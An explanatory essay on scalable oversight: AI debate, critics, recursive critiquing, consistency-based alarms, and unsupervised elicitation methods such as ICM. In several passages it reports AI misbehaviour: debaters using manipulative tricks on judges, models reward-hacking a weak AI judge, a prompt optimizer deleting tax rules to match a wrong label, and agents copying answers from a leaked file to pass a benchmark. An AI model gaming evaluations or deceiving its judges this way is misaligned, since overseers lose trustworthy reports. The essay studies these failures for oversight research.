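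The way debaters argue can also sway a verdict. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which a trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the figure probably overstates the effect of a typical trick. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

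AI judges in a debate may rely on a critic's objections instead of checking the answers themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, and found that adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic spotted wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony. A single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

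Recursive evaluation is another way to make the human task easier. One form, recursive reward modelling, trains a series of AI evaluators, each of which helps people supervise the next. Another relies on the hope that criticising a criticism is easier than criticising the original work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. On school mathematics questions, people who answered directly were right 66 per cent of the time. People who read two such answers and criticised them were right 83 per cent of the time, people who read two criticisms 91 per cent, and people one level higher 94 per cent. Some of that improvement came from putting more work into each question, since a majority vote among direct answers, with about as much total effort as the third level, was right 82 per cent of the time.

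The results were less impressive when AI models wrote the answers and criticisms and people judged only the last level. With a small model on harder mathematics, accuracy rose from 44 per cent for people on their own to 53 and then 56 per cent, but fell to 55 at the highest level. With a larger model it reached 70 per cent and then fell to 66. Wen and colleagues could see where the improvement stopped because the questions came from exams with answer keys. Someone using the method without a key wouldn't know how many levels to use.

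### Whether errors shrink or compound

People increasingly use AI judges to train new models, some of which will become judges themselves. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises the regress problem by asking what would make the earliest AI judges' small mistakes "shrink rather than compound" as later judges build on them. Forethought expects relying on human judgment to become disproportionately expensive as AI takes over more of the work.

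A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that for every error one generation of judges makes, the next makes *k* errors as a result, and that each generation also adds new errors on 1 per cent of cases. Then

next error rate = *k* × current error rate + 1%

If *k* is 0.5, an initial error rate of 10 per cent falls to 6, 4 and 3 per cent, and eventually settles at 2. If *k* is 1, so that nobody corrects anything, the rate rises by one percentage point each time. If *k* is 1.2, it rises to 13, 17 and 21 per cent. The first judges can be imperfect as long as something removes errors faster than the process copies them.

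There are examples of all three. Land found that benchmark builders often take questions from older benchmarks and copy the wrong answer keys too, which is what happens when *k* is 1. Jain and colleagues reduced errors by using human labels to correct for their judges' leniency. Without any labels, their estimates of how often a model's feedback was valid were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five of the six models, the largest error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points.

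Wahi describes a bug in the company's software for turning reviewers' decisions about contracts into labels. The bug marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked clauses required by tax rules. An AI agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. A second model, whose job was to improve the agent's instructions, then deleted the rules about tax so that the agent would agree with the label. This left the agent without instructions to catch the same fault in future contracts.

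Training can have the same effect even when no label is wrong, because a model rewarded for a judge's approval will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. After a while, the share of correct answers fell while the judge's approval kept rising. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every time by writing very long objections, until the researchers limited their length.

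Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied longer chains, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They used four games to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer (in chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91 per cent). The estimate was 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games, and it fell further for stronger systems. These figures are extrapolated from games and so are only rough, but a method that fails about half the time even in debate, its best case, needs some outside check.

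Sometimes that check is accidental. One of the 47 test cases in Wahi's contract benchmark had an absurd answer key, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No honest agent could pass it, so when several agents scored 47 out of 47, their scores were evidence of cheating. The agents had found a file containing the answers and copied them. Without access to the file, the score was 68 per cent. Wahi now deliberately adds an impossible case to each benchmark.

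## Checking AI answers by consistency alone

Like Wahi's impossible test case, a disagreement between two judges reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose the pharmacy gives 100 chatbot answers to two AI judges, which mark each one right or wrong, and the judges disagree on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 30, so they have made at least 30 errors between them. If both were more than 85 per cent accurate, each would have made fewer than 15 errors, for a total of fewer than 30. So at least one judge is no more than 85 per cent accurate.

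Agreement rules out much less than disagreement does. If two judges agree on all 100 answers, they may both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Some researchers therefore use only disagreement, which they treat as a warning. Others train models on whichever answers fit together best. This is more useful if it works, but it is much more likely to go wrong without anyone noticing.

### Alarms that need no answer key

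Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, starts from the regress itself. If nobody knows the right answers and we don't want to trust the experts, he argues, "infinite monitoring chains are inevitable". He proposes an alarm that sounds only when the judges' answers prove that at least one of them falls below a standard the user has set, such as being right more than half the time on each type of item. It works like this:

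1. Count how often each judge gave each possible answer.
2. Suppose that the unknown answer key contains a certain number of each answer.
3. Work out the highest accuracy each judge could have on each type of item, given its counts.
4. Repeat this for every possible key. If no key would let all the judges meet the standard, sound the alarm.

For example, suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers, and the standard is to reject more than half of the wrong answers and approve more than half of the right ones. One judge approves 90 answers and the other approves 30. The first rejects only 10, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 20 answers are wrong. The second approves only 30, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 60 are right. If both met it, there would be fewer than 80 answers in total, so at least one judge must fail.

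Corrada-Emmanuel's own example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' replies and choose the first, the second or a tie. He took 25 comparisons that both GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors had graded. The authors chose the first reply 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. With 25 comparisons and three answers, there are 351 possible keys. He reports in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) that the alarm would sound for any standard above 46 per cent.

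The published counts don't support that figure. Suppose the answer key has the first reply winning 6 times, the second winning 15 times and 4 ties. GPT-4 could then be right on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4, and the benchmark's authors on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4. Both would be right at least two-thirds of the time on every type of item, so only a standard above two-thirds should set off the alarm. This key also fits the counts of how often the two graders gave each pair of answers. The mistake in the example doesn't affect the method, but it means an alarm set at 50 per cent would have missed a real fault. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the grades with a majority of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only 1 of 7 ties, and the benchmark's authors were right on only 1 of the 4 comparisons the first reply had won.

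Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault and doesn't go off when all the judges agree on a mistake. He compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't locate the fire or put it out. Using the alarm also assumes that the test has right answers and is worth taking. If there is an answer key, he suggests treating it as another test taker. When two judges set off no alarm by themselves but do once the key is added, either the key or the judges may be wrong. The human experts on MT-Bench agree with each other about 80 per cent of the time, and two experts who agree at that rate can't both be more than 90 per cent accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel thinks anyone who builds a key from experts' votes should publish a limit of this kind.

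The alarm stops one regress because its last step is arithmetic, so nobody needs another judge to check it. Somebody still has to record the answers correctly and be right that each item has a single correct answer.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more ambitious method that estimates how accurate each source is. Their sources were doctors who had reviewed the same patients' records, and nobody had confirmed the diagnoses. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each doctor's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the doctors who seem better, and repeats both steps until the figures settle. The method has to assume that the doctors' errors are independent.

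A simpler calculation with three judges shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that judge 1 is right with probability *p*₁, whether the answer it is judging is right or wrong, and define *c*₁ = 2*p*₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Do the same for the other two. If their errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which rearranges to

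2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂

Each pair of judges gives an equation like this, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of items, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

*c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *c*₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation, which uses no confirmed answers, gives 80 per cent for judge 2 and 70 per cent for judge 3.

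But *c*₁ could also be −0.8. Judges who were right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, find the same ambiguity in their exact solution for yes-or-no tests, which also assumes independent errors. In practice people choose between the two solutions by assuming that the judges do better than chance, which is the starting credibility that C. I. Lewis said witnesses must have. If the calculation shows that one judge is either always right or always wrong, independently checking a single item is enough to determine which, and therefore how accurate the other judges are.

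The assumption of independence is harder to do without. Suppose all three judges are right 80 per cent of the time, but judges 1 and 2 use the same leaflet and always give the same answer. They agree with each other on every item and with judge 3 on 68 per cent. The formula then gives judges 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100 per cent and judge 3, the only independent one, 68 per cent. These figures are wrong but possible, so they don't alert the user to the problem. Other correlated errors can produce impossible results, which do. With agreement rates of 95, 68 and 64 per cent, for example, judge 1 would have to be right 104 per cent of the time. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) also describes an estimator for independent judges that can signal when their errors are correlated.

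### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns and colleagues used consistency to extract what a model knows in a 2022 method called Contrast-Consistent Search. They put each question to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its internal activity both times. They then trained a probe to score the two versions. If *p*⁺ is the score for "yes" and *p*⁻ the score for "no", training tries to minimise

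(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Neither term uses labels. The first is small if the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should. The second is small if one of the scores is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other property that reverses when the answer does. If a prompt mentions a professor's opinion, "the professor would agree" works as well as "this is true". The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means true, because swapping all the scores leaves its value unchanged. Researchers usually check both directions against the correct labels and report the one that does better.

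Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to fix the first problem with a stronger kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to be an assistant. ICM looks for a set of labels *D* with a high score on

*U*(*D*) = *αP*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

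Here *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example, the model sees all the other labeled examples, and *P* sums the log probabilities the model gives to the chosen labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without *I*, the method could give every example the same label, which would be easy to predict but useless. The number *α* sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

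It started at 50, which gives contradictions very little weight. With natural logarithms, raising the probability of one label from 50 to 52 per cent adds about 2 to the score, as much as removing a contradictory pair (the formula counts each pair twice). So the search also has a separate step for removing contradictions:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
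2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U*, accept it occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

An occasional bad step helps the search escape a set of labels that no single change would improve. The search can also recover from a bad start because it can return to earlier examples. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

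Wen and colleagues trained the model on the finished labels it had produced. They tried this on three tasks: judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The table shows the percentage of test items each model got right.

| Task | Trained on benchmark labels | ICM | Contrast-Consistent Search |
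|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person's label per item) | 68.0 | 53.0 |

On two tasks ICM came within about a point of training on the benchmark's own labels, and on Alpaca it did better than training on people's choices. The most interesting test was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five people were right 60 per cent of the time. ICM was right 80 per cent of the time, about the same as a model that had seen the correct labels. Those labels came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender, so they didn't depend on the judges' skill. This is good evidence that ICM can elicit answers people can't supply.

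Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The poems could be sorted consistently by whether they mentioned the sun, but the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

### How much was ICM's own doing

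ICM needs no human labels, but Wen and colleagues needed labels to show that it worked, just as the pharmacy needed them to test its AI judge. For GSM8K, the "golden" labels depended on the reasoning as well as the final answer, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the reasoning against the benchmark's worked solutions. For Alpaca, a majority of four human labels decided the right answer.

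The consistency rule for TruthfulQA may also have leaked information about the correct labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule required two answers to get the same label exactly when their *correct* labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and all the answers offered for it are wrong. The rule therefore required them to be labelled all true or all false, so a model that correctly labelled one as false could get the rest right too. This probably explains only part of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that dropping the consistency rule made performance on TruthfulQA only moderately worse.

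Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. One of them, bootstrapping, has the model label some examples and then shows it those labels when it answers again. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a *random* label brought it within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The model seems to have mostly needed to see what kind of question it was answering. On the blog posts, they found the untrained model was already right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent in the original report, so ICM had less room to improve it.

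In a rerun of the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the rerun used their settings. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search at peak accuracy, but the method is meant for people who don't have one.

### Three kinds of question that break it

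In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy. In these benchmarks, truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested several methods on them, including Contrast-Consistent Search. They used bootstrapping in place of the much slower ICM, so ICM itself hasn't been tested on these datasets. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, which are far less capable than today's models, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

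The first difficulty is that a method can pick up a feature that stands out more than truth. The researchers took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a sentence in which a professor gave one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another test used statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

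An unbalanced training set causes other problems. Most computer commands that a company might want to screen are harmless, so the researchers tried training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the command sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. With 99 or 100 per cent safe examples, none of the methods that learned from the unlabelled commands scored above 75 per cent. In mathematics, two kinds of probe did as well or better when trained only on wrong solutions, but significantly worse when trained only on right ones.

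Finally, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and give confident scores only to the mathematics. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics answers, which would be 50 per cent if a method treated both kinds of question alike. The share was below 60 per cent for every method. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those answers are consistent with one another, so the method did not penalise them.

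The researchers tried two remedies. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some would detect truth. Some of these ensembles avoided the political trap, but they failed on a similar test in which the model had to pick out sexually explicit comments and labelled toxic ones instead. The other remedy was to use correct labels from a much easier task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. A probe trained only on those labels reached 87 per cent on the commands with the larger Llama model, but only 67 per cent with the smaller one, where 75 per cent was possible with balanced data. Mixing the easy labels with the consistency methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all three difficulties.

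The researchers admit that some of the datasets are artificial. People are unlikely to mix school arithmetic with opinions on gun control. But their broader worry is sound. A company would use these methods where it has no answer key, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did real damage. For example, a model that labelled statements by political leaning rather than truth would still look coherent.

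### What makes coherence work at all

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods can succeed. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model, with each answer conditional on those before it. In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30 per cent. Otherwise, the burgers get mustard or "other" (35 per cent each) and the fries get ketchup or "other" (also 35 per cent each), and each of the four possible combinations has a probability of 17.5 per cent. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair, even though choosing the most likely sauce for each food separately would never select mayonnaise.

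On this account, a debate between two copies of a model is a search for a coherent pair of arguments, and bootstrapping is an approximate search for coherent answers. ICM is a similar method that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. None of these methods uses new labels, so any information about which answers are right must come from elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues say the pretrained model already contains it from its training data.

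Their main theorem concerns a learner that has some correctly labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It chooses answers by how well they fit the labelled examples, with a penalty for answers to which a reference model gives low probability. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy for this learner that holds even in very unlucky cases. That minimum is highest when the reference model is as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available because it has learned from the largest sample.

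This is weaker than it may sound. Raising a guaranteed minimum doesn't make a method the best in ordinary cases, and Qiu and colleagues say plainly that they haven't compared it with other methods. The labelled examples also matter a great deal. A related theorem limits how far a learner's accuracy on *N* labelled examples can differ from its accuracy on all the questions. If its answers take *B* bits to write down using the reference model's probabilities, then with probability 1 − *δ* the difference is at most

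√((2*B* + log₂*e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

Suppose *B* is 100 and *δ* is 0.05. With 10,000 labelled examples the difference is at most 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is at most 32. With 100 examples the limit exceeds 100 points, so it rules out nothing. More coherent answers have a smaller *B*, so they need fewer labels. Without any labels, there is no guarantee.

The experiments are small. With a model of one billion parameters, 40 rounds of searching for coherence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 25 to 36 per cent. Accuracy averaged 46 per cent at each run's best point, but identifying that point requires an answer key. In another experiment, chosen partly because it showed the effect clearly, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions in light of its other answers. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones,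 and it eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, which is what the procedure rewards, but the biology had not improved.

### Answers that are coherent but false

Qiu and colleagues discuss the worry that their method would settle on a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most false systems contradict what the model learned in training, so they start with lower scores. For the method to work, the true answers as a whole must be more probable under the model than its average set of answers, even if a false answer is more probable on some questions. Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may otherwise end in a coherent falsehood, and they leave open whether the training data is enough to single out the truth.

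However, the search looks for the most coherent answers, so the true answers can lose even if they are more coherent than average. If the true answers took 20 bits to write down, the average set 30 and an outdated set 15, the search would select the outdated set.

Suppose the manufacturer has shortened the storage times of ten products, and the model learned mainly from old leaflets. ICM has to label 20 claims, one with the old time and one with the new time for each product. It could mark all the old times true and the new ones false, or the reverse. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so removing contradictions wouldn't help ICM choose the current one. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 in the outdated set and 0.6 in the current one, then with *α* at 50 the scores are about −51 and −511, and ICM picks the outdated set by a wide margin.

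### A foundation in the training data

ICM looks like coherentism in practice. It scores a whole set of labels together and can revise any label to fit the rest, including the first eight. But the objection that a false system can be just as coherent as a true one applies to labels too. The model's probabilities are what separate the two sets of storage times, and the basic search never revises those probabilities. They give some labels more credibility than others before any comparison, and coherence then strengthens that advantage. In the poem task, the probabilities favoured neither side, and coherence didn't help.

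That makes these methods closer to a moderate foundationalism whose foundation lies in the training data. Qiu and colleagues nearly say so when they call the whole process "semi-supervised". The foundation is odd because no one holds it as a set of beliefs or could list its contents. Most of it is testimony that nobody checked before training. A reliabilist could still accept it if the process from writers to model usually yields true answers, but whether it does depends on the subject.

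Pretraining texts are useful because some of their authors looked at coatis or tested insulin, and fitting texts together cannot replace that contact with the world. A coherentist might reply that pretraining is itself a way of fitting millions of texts together, so the supposed foundation is just more coherence. This is partly right, because a model can learn that a careless web page conflicts with a hundred better ones. But it would learn "Brazilian aardvark" just as readily from a hundred pages that all copied one student's joke. Qiu and colleagues' own example of progress, the rejection of moral defences of slavery, relies on incoherence with *new* observations.

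A single outside check could therefore help the pharmacy more than another search for coherence. Suppose someone calls the manufacturer about one of the ten products and gets the right storage time with probability 0.95. The two sets of labels disagree about that product, so if they are the only candidates and the manufacturer gives the new time, the odds in favour of the current set are multiplied by 19. If the manufacturer changed all ten times in the same revision, that call also corrects the other nine. The pharmacy would have to ask whether it did, because the labels look equally consistent either way.
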